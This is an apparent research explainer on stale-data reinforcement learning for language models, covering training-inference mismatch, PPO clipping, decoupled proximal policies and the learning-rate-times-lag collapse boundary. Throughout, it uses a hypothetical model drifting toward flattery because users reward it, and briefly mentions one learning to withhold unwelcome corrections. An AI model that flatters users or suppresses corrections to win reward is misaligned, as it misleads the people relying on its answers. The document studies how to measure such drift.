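A mismatch between training and inference software can ruin training even with no policy lag. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) isolates the effect with an inference engine whose probabilities match the training engine's exactly. The researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter model with one gradient step per batch, so the data were nominally on-policy. With a standard inference engine, the training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 after step 280. With the matching engine, it rose to 0.753. The average disagreement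 per token was small, but in a related run with a smaller model, the two engines' probabilities for a few tokens differed by a factor of about 2.7.

Neither of the usual ways to fill in the denominator solved the problem. If the training engine recomputes the old probabilities, they differ from the ones that generated the responses, which skews the update. If the inference engine supplies its own probabilities, as in FlashREINFORCE, the denominator is right, but the trainer still improves the training engine's version of the policy, while users talk to the inference engine's version. In a check on early training with a small model, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the opposite direction to the feedback. The researchers found a combination of existing corrections that closely tracked the matching engine.

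The mismatch also changes during training. *Beyond Precision* (2026) reports that the size of the mismatch depends on the model's current weights, and that smaller updates suppress it. A measurement taken before a large update may therefore not hold afterwards.

### What no weight can restore

Suppose the original model flatters only 0.01% of the time. A batch of 1,000 episodes then has about a 90% chance (0.9999^1000) of containing no flattering answers for the trainer to reweight. In that case, all the stored answers are accurate and have the same weight, so the effective sample size (ESS) is 1,000, the maximum. The usual warning sign, a low ESS, doesn't appear because ESS measures only how evenly the weights are spread across the logged responses, not whether any kinds of response are missing.

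Nearly all the remaining batches contain exactly one flattering answer. For a learner at 16.4%, that answer has a weight of 1,640, and the ESS is about 2. The weighted count of flattering answers should be 164. The estimate is unbiased but never close to that value, because it is zero in nine batches out of ten and at least 1,640 in the rest.

Reweighting also can't account for how people would have reacted to a different model. The probability of a multi-turn conversation depends on the user's messages as well as the model's. Li shows that the trainer can normally ignore the user's part because the terms for everything outside the policy appear in both the numerator and the denominator, so they cancel. This works only if users respond to the new model exactly as they did to the old one, given the same conversation so far. The way they rate responses and the kinds of questions they bring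 must also stay the same.

Months with a more flattering assistant could change all of these. People might come to expect praise and rate answers without it lower, or they might tire of it. They might also start asking for reassurance where they used to ask for facts. The correct weight would then need another factor, the probability of each user message after experience with the newer model divided by its probability before that experience. The developer knows neither probability and can't estimate the first from the old log, because nobody in it had used the newer model.

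## What does PPO-style clipping do to a large, rare update?

Importance weights change how much each old response counts, but they don't limit how far training moves the model. Most language-model trainers limit this movement by clipping. Clipping has no effect on the first step after fresh data arrive, but on later steps it caps how much a rare behaviour can grow before the developer collects new data. A study with a few large batches can therefore show much less drift than a frequently updated product with the same settings.

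### The objective and its cases

Clipping comes from Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* so that a trainer could safely take many steps on one batch. The trainer maximises the average, over the batch, of

min( w · A, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ).

Here w is the importance weight and A is the advantage. The clip function leaves w alone inside the range and replaces it with the nearest limit outside. A common choice is ε = 0.2, which gives a range of 0.8 to 1.2. The effect on a response depends on the sign of its advantage and on where its ratio lies:

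| Advantage | Ratio below 0.8 | Ratio from 0.8 to 1.2 | Ratio above 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Push up | Push up | No push |
| Negative | No push | Push down | Push down |

If a response has A = 1 and w = 1.3, the minimum of 1.3 and 1.2 is 1.2. It stays at 1.2 if w rises further, so the gradient is zero. If A = −1 and w = 0.7, the minimum of −0.7 and −0.8 is −0.8, which stays the same if w falls further, so the gradient is again zero. But if A = 1 and w = 0.7, the minimum is 0.7, and making the response more likely still raises the objective, so clipping never prevents training from undoing a move in the wrong direction.

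GRPO applies this rule to each token separately. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, which is the response's reward minus the average for its group, divided by the group's standard deviation.

When a trainer starts on a fresh batch, the learner policy and the behaviour policy are the same, so every probability ratio between them is 1, apart from software mismatch. Schulman and colleagues point out that the clipped and unclipped objectives have the same gradient at that point. Clipping therefore has no effect if the trainer takes only one step per batch, however large the step. For example, one step with a huge learning rate could raise the rate of flattery from 1% to 50%, and clipping would not prevent it.

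On later steps, clipping removes the reward for moving further, but it doesn't prevent the policy from doing so. If a ratio is 1.19 and the next step takes it to 1.5, the objective has no term that pulls it back. *Stale but Stable* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) adds that clipping applies only to the tokens that the old policy sampled. If every possible token's ratio stayed between 0.8 and 1.2, at most 10% of the probability could move from some tokens to others. PPO doesn't guarantee this, because the probabilities of unsampled tokens can change freely.

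Clipping only partly limits how far the policy can change, but it still helps a lot. Schulman and colleagues compared objectives on seven simulated robotics tasks, using a scale on which a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. Clipping averaged 0.82 with ε = 0.2, 0.76 with ε = 0.1, and 0.70 with ε = 0.3. Without any limit, the average was −0.39.

### A ceiling on rare behaviour

In the flattery example, flattering answers have a positive advantage, and their ratio is the current p divided by the p of the model that users talked to. Clipping removes their gradient once p has grown by a factor of 1.2. If the model that users talked to flatters 1% of the time, these answers stop raising p at 1.2%, no matter how many of them the batch contains or how many steps the trainer takes.

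After n batches, the ceiling is 1% × 1.2ⁿ. It reaches 50% after 22 batches (ln 50 / ln 1.2 ≈ 21.5). In a study that represents six months with six rounds of data collection, the ceiling would reach about 3%.

The frequent-update run has the same ε but no such ceiling, because it takes one step on each batch and so every step starts at a ratio of 1. If the gradients are large enough, a single update can make flattery more than 1.2 times as likely. Copying a product's clipping range into a study with fewer, larger rounds therefore adds a restriction that the product doesn't have.

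### Why the ceiling leaks

Accurate answers continue to contribute to the update after clipping stops the flattering ones from contributing. Suppose a flattering answer earns Δ more than an accurate one, and the trainer uses the batch average as its baseline. The advantages are then 0.99Δ for flattering answers and −0.01Δ for accurate ones. The negative advantage makes accurate answers less likely, which makes flattery more likely. This effect supplies 1% of the total push on θ, and it continues until the ratio for accurate answers falls below 0.8, which happens when p, the probability of a flattering answer, reaches 20.8%.

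With plain gradient steps, this leak is slow. Going from 1.2% to 20.8% takes about 500 times as many steps as going from 1% to 1.2%. But many trainers use Adam, an optimiser that divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of its recent size. If the remaining gradient is small but steady, Adam could scale it up until the steps are almost as large as before.

Optimisers usually follow an average of recent gradients, so momentum continues to move the parameters after the current gradient drops to zero. If the average retains 90% of its value at each step, this extra movement totals about nine ordinary steps.

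In a real language model, different prompts also share parameters. Flattery may have reached the clipping limit on requests for feedback on essays but not on business plans. The business-plan samples still contribute gradient, and the parameters they change may affect answers about essays too.

The 22-batch figure also treats a whole answer as one action. If flattery and accuracy differ only in a single opening word, token-level clipping gives the same result. But if the difference is spread over ten tokens, each token's probability can grow by a factor of 1.2 per batch, and the whole answer's by 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2. Flattery could then reach 50% in three batches. The ceiling is therefore a rough guide to when the main push stops, and actual drift could far exceed it.

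### More data goes unused as the policy moves

As the learner moves away from the behaviour policy, more tokens pass the limit and stop contributing to the update. *BAPO* (2025) reports GRPO results at several levels of staleness. With staler data, the trainer clipped more tokens, training was less stable, and the model's entropy (the variety in its choice of tokens) fell faster.

Tian, Xie and Wei (2026) come closest to testing large, rare updates. In *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, they had a frozen 7-billion-parameter model answer a large set of mathematics problems, then took 1,024 training steps on the answers. With the usual clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2, the trainer clipped a growing share of tokens and accuracy levelled off early. A looser range of 0 to 5 restored fast learning at first, but the run later collapsed.

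They traced the collapse to answers with negative advantages. Training had made some tokens in those answers at least 10,000 times less likely than when the old model wrote them. The current model would almost never reach the text after such a token, yet token-level GRPO still trained on that text at nearly full strength. Ignoring the text after the rare token kept training stable, but ignoring only the token didn't help.

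The paper's method, μ-GRPO, keeps the loose range and drops any below-average response that contains such a token. Over 4,096 steps, it collected data four times, whereas standard GRPO would have done so 1,024 times. Its average accuracy matched or exceeded standard GRPO's on four of five models, and training took about a third less time.

Zheng, Zhao and Chen (2025) also find that clipping discards useful information from stale data. With responses 256 updates old, training without clipping initially did better than clipped GRPO, and sometimes as well as training on fresh data, but it later collapsed. Many of the tokens that GRPO discarded came at points where the model had been unsure how to continue, and such tokens often matter most in a chain of reasoning.

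Zheng and colleagues' remedy, M2PO, replaces the fixed limit on each token with what *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* calls a second-moment trust region. A second moment is an average of squares, so the limit applies to the spread of the whole batch. The probabilities of a few tokens can change a lot if most of the others have barely changed. Zheng and colleagues report that M2PO discarded far fewer tokens than GRPO and matched on-policy accuracy across eight mathematics benchmarks, even when all the data were at least 256 updates old.

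A wider clipping range may be enough when the data aren't too old. Yao and colleagues trained a small model on school mathematics and found that clipping at 0.2 worked about equally well with and without importance weights, while removing the clipping led to collapse. Widening the range to 0.4–3 sped up learning without making it unstable, except in a stress test where all the data came from the initial model, the setup that most resembles a batched run.

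### Separating the two old policies

Hilton and colleagues noticed that PPO uses the old policy for two unrelated purposes. As the denominator of the importance weight, it has to be the behaviour policy, or the correction is wrong. As the centre of the clipping range, it can be any recent policy. They call this second one the proximal policy and rewrite the objective as the average of

(π_prox / μ) · min( v · A, clip(v, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ), with v = π_θ / π_prox.

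The factor in front corrects for the age of the data, and clipping limits movement away from the proximal policy. Inside the clipping range, the product of the two ratios is π_θ/μ, the full importance weight. If ε is infinite, nothing is clipped, so the proximal policy always cancels out and the gradient is the ordinary importance-weighted one.

They tested this decoupled objective on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with randomly generated levels. They held the data in a buffer for a fixed number of iterations, each 65,536 game steps, before training on them. When ordinary PPO used a recent policy for both the importance weights and the limit on updates, the weights were wrong and training became highly unstable after even a short delay. When it used the behaviour policy for both, the limit slowed learning, though this restriction helped once the data were very old. The decoupled version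 lost little performance until the data were about eight iterations old.

Hilton and colleagues conclude that it matters how fast the policy changes, not how far it is from the behaviour policy in itself. A recent proximal policy controls that speed directly. They make the proximal policy a running average of the learner's weights, so it follows the learner at a controllable distance. This adds about 30% to PPO's computation, not counting the computation needed to run the games.

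### Changing the batch size without changing the result

The decoupled objective also lets Hilton and colleagues change the batch size while keeping the learning curve roughly the same, measured against the number of examples processed. They call this batch size-invariance. When the batch size is divided by c, the other settings change as follows:

| Setting | Adjustment |
|---|---|
| Learning rate, plain gradient descent | Divide by c |
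| Step size, Adam | Divide by √c |
| Average age of the proximal policy, in gradient steps | Multiply by c |
| Number of iterations used to estimate the mean and spread of the advantages | Multiply by c |

Adam needs a smaller step-size adjustment because it divides by the gradient's typical size, which grows as smaller batches make the gradients noisier. Shrinking the batch by a factor of c increases the noise by a factor of √c, so Adam already makes part of the correction. In the paper's set-up, cutting the batch to a quarter of its size would mean lowering the Adam step size from 0.0005 to 0.00025 and raising the average age of the proximal policy from 8 gradient steps to 32.

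The main test used Phasic Policy Gradient, a relative of PPO that passes over each batch only once when it updates the policy. It varied the batch size by running 256, 64, 16, 4 or 1 copies of each game in parallel. Final scores at the largest and smallest batch sizes differed by an average of 0.052 on a normalised scale. Most of this came from one game, Heist, where the difference was 0.55. Without Heist, the average was 0.019. Further experiments did not explain why Heist differed from the other games.

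Leaving out the Adam rule widened the gap between the largest and smallest batches the most, by 0.709, compared with 0.224 for the advantage estimates and 0.041 for the proximal policy's age. Dividing Adam's step size by c worked worse than dividing it by √c.

A study that compresses deployment needs larger batches instead of smaller ones. If one update replaces thirty, the rules give an Adam step about 5.5 times larger and an average proximal policy age of 8/30 of a gradient step, or about a quarter, so the proximal policy is nearly identical to the learner's current policy. The rules also hold only below the critical batch size, and a batch that covers a month of drift may be far larger than that.

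Even within the range where their results hold, the experiments compare only final game scores. Two models could earn the same score with quite different habits, so the same score doesn't mean they drifted equally far. The players in these tests were also programs in a fixed environment, whereas users adapt to the model.

### A cheaper proximal policy and a stricter range

Computing the proximal policy's probabilities requires running the model over the batch again. Li, Wu and Shen (2026) avoid this in *A-3PO* by interpolating between two sets of probabilities that the trainer already has:

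log π_prox = α log μ + (1 − α) log π_θ, with α = 1/d,

where d is the number of training steps by which the data are out of date (at d = 0, α is 1). The ratio that the trainer clips then becomes (π_θ/μ)^(1/d). With data eight steps old, an answer has to become 1.2⁸, or about 4.3, times more likely before clipping stops its push.

| Training set-up | Method | Final reward | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
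| 1.5-billion-parameter model, school mathematics | Synchronous GRPO | 0.793 | 2.36 |
| | Recomputed proximal policy | 0.797 | 1.82 |
| | A-3PO | 0.791 | 1.53 |
| 8-billion-parameter model, harder mathematics | Synchronous GRPO | 0.443 | 26.15 |
| | Recomputed proximal policy | 0.627 | 16.10 |
| | A-3PO | 0.623 | 14.54 |

The shortcut takes 10–16% less training time than recomputing the proximal policy and barely lowers reward. The poor result for synchronous GRPO on the larger model is odd, because its data were the freshest. Poorly suited settings may explain it, and it isn't good evidence that stale data help. Li and colleagues also cite A-3PO's low number of clipped tokens as a sign of stable updates. But taking the d-th root of a ratio pulls it towards 1, so the trainer would clip fewer tokens even if the policy moved just as far.

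Yang and colleagues go the opposite way with their Staleness-Adaptive Trust Region (SAT), which tightens the range for the tokens that have moved most. SAT takes the absolute logarithm of each token's ratio and finds the value q that 90% of the batch doesn't exceed. For a token with a larger value u, it multiplies ε by

1 / (1 + (u/q)²).

A token just past q keeps about half of the usual range, so its upper limit is 1.1. At twice q, the upper limit is 1.04. SAT tightens the limit only in the direction the token has already moved, so it doesn't affect updates that bring the token back.

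The tests used a 30-billion-parameter model and mathematics problems, with new weights reaching the generating machines after every training step or every eight. The method with the highest score at both intervals combined SAT with GSPO, which clips an average ratio for the whole response, and R3, which makes the trainer reuse the internal routing choices made during generation. The table gives accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems:

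| Method | Interval of 1 step | Interval of 8 steps |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 31.25% | 30.17% |
| GSPO | 32.25% | 31.46% |
| GSPO with R3 | 34.00% | 33.13% |
| DPPO | 33.96% | 32.71% |
| SAT, GSPO and R3 | 35.83% | 34.79% |

SAT itself accounts for less than two points of the gain, based on the comparison with GSPO and R3. This difference is weak evidence because one problem is worth 3.3 points and the scores come from each run's best checkpoint. The stronger result is that plain GRPO and GSPO collapsed late in training at the longer interval, while the SAT runs did not.

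DPPO, an earlier method included in the comparison, limits the change in a token's probability instead of the ratio. If a token was rare under the old policy, its probability can therefore grow many times larger before it reaches the limit.

### Which remedies suppress the drift?

These methods aim for stable training and high reward. A study of drift has another requirement, which is that the method mustn't prevent the behaviour from changing as it would in deployment. In the flattery example, the rules differ greatly in how long they let flattering answers push during one frozen batch. The table starts from 1% flattery, treats each answer as one token and ignores the leaks:

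| Rule | Level at which the push stops | Batches needed to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, upper limit 1.2 | 1.2% | 22 |
| Wide range, upper limit 3 | 3% | 4 |
| μ-GRPO, upper limit 5 | 5% | 3 |
| A-3PO, after d training steps | 1.2ᵈ% | 1, if d reaches 22 |
| SAT | Just after the first step | Depends on the size of the first step |

SAT is so restrictive here because accurate answers make up 99% of the batch. If one step raises θ by 0.01, the flattering answers' log-ratio is about 99 times as large as that of the accurate ones. The accurate answers set q, so SAT shrinks the range for flattering answers by a factor of nearly 10,000, and they stop contributing to the update at once. In a real batch, many tokens change for many reasons, which would raise q and soften the effect. But SAT slows whatever has changed most, which may be the behaviour of interest in a study of drift.

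The decoupled objective can raise the ceiling only if the proximal policy changes while the trainer works through the batch. In the software library that Li describes, the decoupled mode computes the proximal policy once and freezes it for all updates on a batch. In a batched run, this snapshot has the same weights as the model that users talked to, so the ceiling stays at 1.2%. Hilton and colleagues' version uses a running average, so the clipping range moves with the learner, and flattery could pass 50% in one batch.

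M2PO should also limit changes to rare behaviour fairly loosely, because ten flattering answers in a thousand contribute little to an average over the batch. μ-GRPO's rule for dropping responses wouldn't affect flattering answers while users reward them. It could slow drift caused by punishment, such as a model learning to withhold unwelcome corrections, because it discards disliked answers once the model has nearly stopped giving them.

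Lifting the clipping limit doesn't make the result accurate, because all the data still come from the original model. A permissive method could produce more drift than frequent updates would, while a strict one would probably produce less.

The usual diagnostics can miss the suppression. Hilton and colleagues advise monitoring the share of ratios that the trainer clips. They suspect the learning rate is too high if that share is well above 10% with one pass over the data, or 20% with several. When p passes 1.2% in the example, the trainer clips ten answers out of a thousand. Those ten are all the flattering answers in the batch, but the clipped share is only 1%, which looks healthy.

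## How much staleness can training take before it fails?

The amount of staleness training can take depends on the learning rate. When researchers varied the synchronisation interval and the learning rate together, whether training failed depended on the product of the two. Some of the failing runs improved for hundreds of updates first, so a short experiment can't show that a given amount of staleness is safe.

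### Generating and learning at the same time

The evidence comes from asynchronous training, which developers adopted for speed. In synchronous training, the trainer waits for the slowest response in each batch, and then the generating machines wait for the trainer. In asynchronous training, both keep working. When Li and colleagues compared the two on six GPUs, an update took 97 seconds with synchronous training and 26 seconds with asynchronous training. Asynchronous training introduces lag, but researchers can also set the lag on purpose, by sending out new weights less often or by admitting older responses, and measure the effect.

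Trading freshness for speed is a recent idea in language-model training. *GAC* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2026) traces it to 2024 work by Noukhovitch and colleagues on asynchronous RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), which deliberately reused off-policy data to speed up training. AReaL, a 2025 system for training reasoning models, let several versions of the model contribute to a single response. It keeps lag tolerable by limiting how far generation can run ahead of training and by prioritizing the oldest responses. DORA, a 2026 system, keeps a window of recent versions and moves it forward only when the trainer has received every response from the oldest one. Tight limits like these keep the data fresh but leave some machines idle, and developers have mostly set them by hand.

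Li and colleagues tested how a limit on staleness affects learning by training Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on mathematics problems using only responses at most k updates old. Over the first 400 steps, larger values of k slowed early learning, most clearly at k = 8, but they report no breakdown at that lag.

### A boundary set by interval and learning rate

Song and colleagues tested how much staleness training could take before it failed. They trained two Llama models, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, on 7,500 problems from MATH, a standard mathematics benchmark. A program checked each final answer and gave a reward of 1 or 0. Each update used eight responses to each of 256 prompts. They used plain GRPO with the usual clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2, a small penalty for moving away from the original model, and no other correction for staleness.

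The system replaced the generating model every S updates, and the learning rate η stayed constant throughout a run. A run counted as collapsed if the average training reward dropped abruptly and severely. The table shows how many updates the learner had made by the time of the collapse. Both models gave the same results:

| Synchronisation interval S | η = 10⁻⁶ | η = 5 × 10⁻⁷ | η = 2 × 10⁻⁷ | η = 10⁻⁷ |
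|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 64 | Stable | Stable |
| 16 | 32 | 64 | 160 | Stable |
| 32 | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

Sη was at most 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ in the three stable runs and at least 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ in the nine that collapsed. Doubling the interval from 8 to 16 halved the largest learning rate at which training remained stable.

Song and colleagues did four longer runs of the 3-billion-parameter model at S = 32, using learning rates from 5 × 10⁻⁸ to 8 × 10⁻⁸. None collapsed in about 1,400 updates. The highest rate gives a product of 2.56 × 10⁻⁶, which narrows the boundary for this model to between that and 3.2 × 10⁻⁶.

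How many updates of lag training can tolerate depends on the learning rate. Training was stable with an interval of 32 at a learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁸, but collapsed with an interval of 8 at 5 × 10⁻⁷.

The run with S = 32 and η = 10⁻⁶ closely resembles a batched run. The trainer made 32 updates on about 65,000 responses from the original model, and the first updated model it sent out had already collapsed.

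### A budget that runs out

The interval affected whether a run collapsed, but not when. Within each column of the table, every run that collapsed did so after the same number of updates. Halving the learning rate doubled that number. In all nine collapsed runs,

t · η = 3.2 × 10⁻⁵,

where t is the number of updates before collapse. An unstable run behaves as if it had a fixed budget of learning rate to spend, and a lower rate spends it more slowly.

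Lowering the learning rate can postpone a collapse without preventing it. At S = 32, cutting η from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ moved the collapse from update 32 to update 320. Cutting it slightly further, to 8 × 10⁻⁸, took the run below the stability boundary. If this cut had only delayed the collapse in proportion, the run would have collapsed at update 400, but it was still stable at about 1,400.

An unstable run can look healthy at first. The unstable 3-billion-parameter models could improve on both their training problems and separate test problems before losing those gains.

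The budget depends on the set-up. Song and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on a different set of mathematics problems at S = 16. The model collapsed after 64, 128 and 320 updates at the three higher learning rates, which gives a budget of 6.4 × 10⁻⁵, twice that of the Llama models. At η = 10⁻⁷ it was still stable after about 800 updates, although that budget would have run out at 640.

Suppose the Llama results applied to a study that represents six months with six rounds of thirty updates. At η = 2 × 10⁻⁷, Sη would be 6 × 10⁻⁶, well above the boundary, and the budget would run out at update 160, during the last round. The researchers would see five rounds of apparently normal training and then a broken final model. At η = 10⁻⁷, Sη would be 3 × 10⁻⁶, which lies in the gap the experiments left open. If that run was unstable, it would collapse around update 320, but the study would end at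 update 180, so the researchers would not see the collapse.

### How stale data can push a model off course

Song and colleagues also derived a limit on how much stale data can distort an update. Let δ be the difference between the average gradient from the old policy's responses and the average gradient that fresh responses would give. If the policy and its gradients change smoothly in the region where training takes place, then

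‖δ‖ ≤ C · ‖θ − φ‖ ≤ C · U · k · η.

Here θ is the learner's parameters, φ is the behaviour policy's parameters, and k is the lag. U is an upper limit on the size of the optimiser's step before scaling by η. C measures how sensitive the gradient is to a mismatch between the policies. It has two parts because an old policy produces different responses and changes the weight the training objective gives each one.

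The limit rises with the lag and returns to 0 each time the generating model is replaced. Its average over a cycle is C · U · η · (S − 1)/2, which is roughly proportional to Sη, the same product that defines the stability boundary.

This limits the size of the bias but not its direction. A bias that pulls the learner back towards the old policy may do little harm, but one that pushes the learner further in the direction it has just moved can make that movement self-reinforcing.

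GRPO can push in this harmful way because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose users in the flattery example gave a reward of 1 to every flattering answer and 0 to every accurate one. In a large group, the standard deviation would be about √(p(1 − p)), where p is the rate of flattery. Dividing by it multiplies the push by about 10 when p is 1%, but only by about 3.3 when p is 10%. If the learner has reached 10% and the data still come from the 1% model, the old multiplier makes the push about three times as strong as it would be with fresh data.

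This calculation assumes exact importance weights for whole responses and no clipping, which would weaken the effect. The effect also disappears in groups of two or three responses and reverses once p passes 50%. Song and colleagues therefore don't claim that stale data always reinforce a movement.

To explain their results, they also assume that the reinforced direction survives each replacement of the generating model. Movement in that direction would then sustain itself when the product of average lag and learning rate is above a certain threshold and die out below it, which would produce the stability boundary.

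The fixed budget would come from Adam's scaling of the gradient, which limits how much a stronger gradient can lengthen a step. Once the learner is moving steadily in one direction, it covers about the same distance for each unit of learning rate, so it leaves the region where old data are still a usable guide after a roughly fixed total learning rate, summed over steps. More lag strengthens the bias, but it can't lengthen steps that are already at their maximum size.

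The explanation fits the results but remains a hypothesis. Song and colleagues propose ways to test it, such as comparing stale and fresh gradients at the same point in training and measuring how far the parameters move. They report no results from these tests.

The collapse times in the table are also approximate. A collapse shows up in the responses of a newly installed model, so Song and colleagues date it to the update when the system installed that model. At S = 32 and η = 10⁻⁷, the learner could have failed at any point in the 32 updates before update 320. If one budget applies to all the Llama runs, it lies between 2.88 × 10⁻⁵ and 3.2 × 10⁻⁵.

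The researchers ran most configurations with only one random seed. For the larger Llama model at S = 32, three seeds gave identical collapse times at all four learning rates in the table, which suggests that chance played little part there. A "stable" run is one that hadn't collapsed when the researchers stopped it. The trainer used plain GRPO, so the corrective objectives discussed earlier might move the boundary between stable and collapsed runs.

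### Successive gradients start to agree

Xu and colleagues found a pattern in the gradients that often appears before a collapse. They compared each gradient g with the previous one by calculating the cosine of the angle between them:

cₜ = (gₜ · gₜ₋₁) / (‖gₜ‖ · ‖gₜ₋₁‖).

A value of 1 means the two gradients point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. When four models trained on fresh data, between 83% and 99% of these values were within 0.05 of zero. With stale data, the values became much larger and more erratic.

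In the main test of lag, Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. Training was stable with fresh data, but with stale data it collapsed and never recovered. The collapse came near update 220 at a lag of 8, 150 at a lag of 16, and 130 at a lag of 32. The agreement between gradients rose about 40 updates before the collapse at a lag of 8 (around update 180) and about 70 updates before it at a lag of 16 (around update 80).

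Stale responses don't reflect what the last update changed, so the trainer may make the same correction repeatedly. Updates in the same direction also move the model much further than updates in different directions. Thirty-two equal steps in the same direction end 32 step lengths from the start, while 32 equal steps at right angles to one another end about 5.7 step lengths away (√32).

Their remedy, Gradient Alignment Control (GAC), leaves the gradient unchanged when |c| is at most 0.05. Between 0.05 and 0.3, it shrinks the part of the gradient that points along the previous one, multiplying it by 0.05/|c|. At 0.3 or above, it skips the update.

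At a lag of 16, GAC brought accuracy close to that of training on fresh data. The table shows averages over seven mathematics benchmarks:

| Model | Fresh data | Stale data, GRPO | Stale data, M2PO | Stale data, GAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 24.9% | 21.4% | 22.8% | 24.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 38.9% | 32.9% | 33.6% | 38.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.4% | 47.0% | 49.7% | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.8% | 48.0% | 49.8% | 53.7% |

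M2PO fell 2 to 5 points short of on-policy training here, although Zheng and colleagues, who developed it, reported that it matched on-policy training with far older data. How much lag a method tolerates evidently depends on the test set-up.

GAC's success is evidence that agreement between gradients helps cause collapse. The evidence isn't conclusive, because GAC also makes some gradients smaller, which could help by itself.

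Agreement between gradients is also an unreliable warning of collapse. In Song and colleagues' run at S = 32 and η = 10⁻⁷, just above the boundary, it fell to about 0.05, much as it does in stable runs, and rose again only shortly before training collapsed. This happened with all three seeds.

GAC could also interfere with a study of drift. If users consistently reward flattery, successive gradients will agree on increasing it even when all the data are fresh. In a small batch, noise hides most of this agreement. Song and colleagues approximate the cosine as

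c ≈ SNR / (1 + SNR),

where SNR is the strength of the consistent part of the gradient relative to the noise, both measured as squares. A cosine of 0.05 corresponds to an SNR of about 0.053. A batch thirty times larger would raise the SNR to about 1.6 and the cosine to about 0.61. With its default settings, GAC would skip that update, even though the data were fresh and the larger batch had only made a real preference easier to see.

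### The same learning rate with different outcomes

The late collapses that Yang and colleagues observed could also follow apparent progress. In one comparison, the score on an evaluation benchmark stayed near 0.30 at an interval of 1. At an interval of 8, where the data was staler, the score was higher until shortly before the run failed. It peaked near 0.34, then fell to about 0.14 by step 449.

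All four groups ran experiments at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, so their results are easy to compare:

| Experiment at η = 10⁻⁶ | Interval or lag, in updates | Updates before collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues, Llama 1B and 3B | Interval of 8, 16 or 32 | 32 |
| Song and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | Interval of 16 | 64 |
| Xu and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B | Lag of 8, 16 or 32 | About 220, 150 or 130 |
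| Yang and colleagues, Qwen3-30B, plain GRPO and GSPO | Interval of 8 | About 425 or more |
| Li and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | Lag of up to 8 | None reported in 400 |

(The paper by Yang and colleagues gives steps 429 and 424 both as the times of collapse and as the times of the best scores, so the exact timing is uncertain.)

The boundary found with the Llama models fits these results fairly well. In every row, the learning rate multiplied by the interval or maximum lag is at least 8 × 10⁻⁶, well above the boundary, and all but one of the set-ups collapsed. The exception may have had a lower average lag than its limit suggests, or it might have collapsed later.

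A developer can't take a safe number of updates from someone else's paper, because it varies between models and set-ups. At the same learning rate, plain GRPO in the 30-billion-parameter experiment lasted at least 13 times as long as the Llama runs. Song and colleagues recommend a coarse set of trial runs for each model and set-up, followed by a test that lasts as long as the intended training.

The results also conflict on whether more lag brings collapse sooner. In Xu and colleagues' runs, quadrupling the lag cut the time to collapse by about 40%, but in the Llama runs more lag made no difference. The two sets of runs used the same batch sizes, clipping ranges and optimisers, but different models and sampling temperatures. Both results fit Song and colleagues' explanation, in which lag should affect the timing of collapse only until the learner reaches full speed. Nobody has measured whether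 the Qwen model was still below that speed.

Yang and colleagues' measurements give another reason not to judge staleness by the interval alone. They measured the mismatch that the trainer had to handle late in training, taking the average difference between the log-probabilities computed by the training and generating software. Raising the interval from 1 to 8 increased this difference from 0.0103 to 0.0110 with plain GRPO, but from 0.0058 to 0.0218 with GRPO and R3.

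### Lag before and after a response is complete

The source of the lag matters as well as its size. In Li and colleagues' unfiltered runs, machines generated responses faster than the trainer could use them. Waiting lag, which builds up after a response is complete, grew with the backlog, while generation lag, which builds up while the response is being written, stayed fairly steady.

The backlog made the data older without speeding up training, so Li and colleagues tried discarding part of it. Their method, PACE, bases the share it discards on the size of the surplus. If 150 responses are waiting and the target is 100, it aims to discard a third, although it smooths this share over time.

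Discarding the oldest responses could bias the training data. Long responses take more time to write and often belong to harder problems, so a rule based on age alone would favour short responses to easy problems. PACE therefore checks how much the model's probabilities for the text written so far have changed since it wrote that text. If they have changed little, PACE gives generation lag less weight, but it always counts waiting lag in full.

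| Method | Qwen3-8B, single answers | Qwen3-4B, with code execution | Seconds per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | 41.1% | 45.1% | 97.0 |
| Asynchronous, no filter | 36.3% | 29.2% | 26.2 |
| PACE, generation lag only | 36.2% | 44.2% | not reported |
| PACE, both kinds counted in full | 39.2% | 45.8% | 26.5 |
| PACE, adjusted generation lag | 41.3% | 47.9% | 28.2 |

The accuracy figures are averages over six mathematics benchmarks, taken from each run's best evaluation in the first 300 steps. A filter that ignored waiting lag gave no benefit on single answers, but it did much better than no filter when the model could also run code.

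A product that learns from users could have a similar problem. Discarding late reactions would favour people who respond quickly and tasks whose results are easy to judge right away.

PACE would help little in a batched run. The same model version produced all the responses, so each update makes them all one update older, and the trainer has no fresher ones to choose.

### From checked answers to human reactions

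Each of these experiments used mathematics problems whose answers a program could check. This makes a collapse easy to recognise. The grading standard stays the same throughout, so the reward falls when the model gets worse.

Harmful drift in a product might raise the reward. If users reward flattery, a model that becomes steadily more flattering will earn more reward and count as stable by Song and colleagues' definition. A batched run below their boundary is unlikely to break down, but it could still drift differently from a run with frequent updates.

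A learned reward model can also hide a collapse, because it may keep giving high scores after people have stopped liking the answers. Anyone testing staleness with such a model would need separate human ratings to detect the collapse.

The cause of instability may also differ. A user of a live product usually sees only one response to a prompt. Without a group of responses, the trainer has no group standard deviation to divide by, so stale data can't reinforce a movement through that division. It may still do so in other ways, such as through a reward model that was trained on old reactions and repeats the same mistake at every update.

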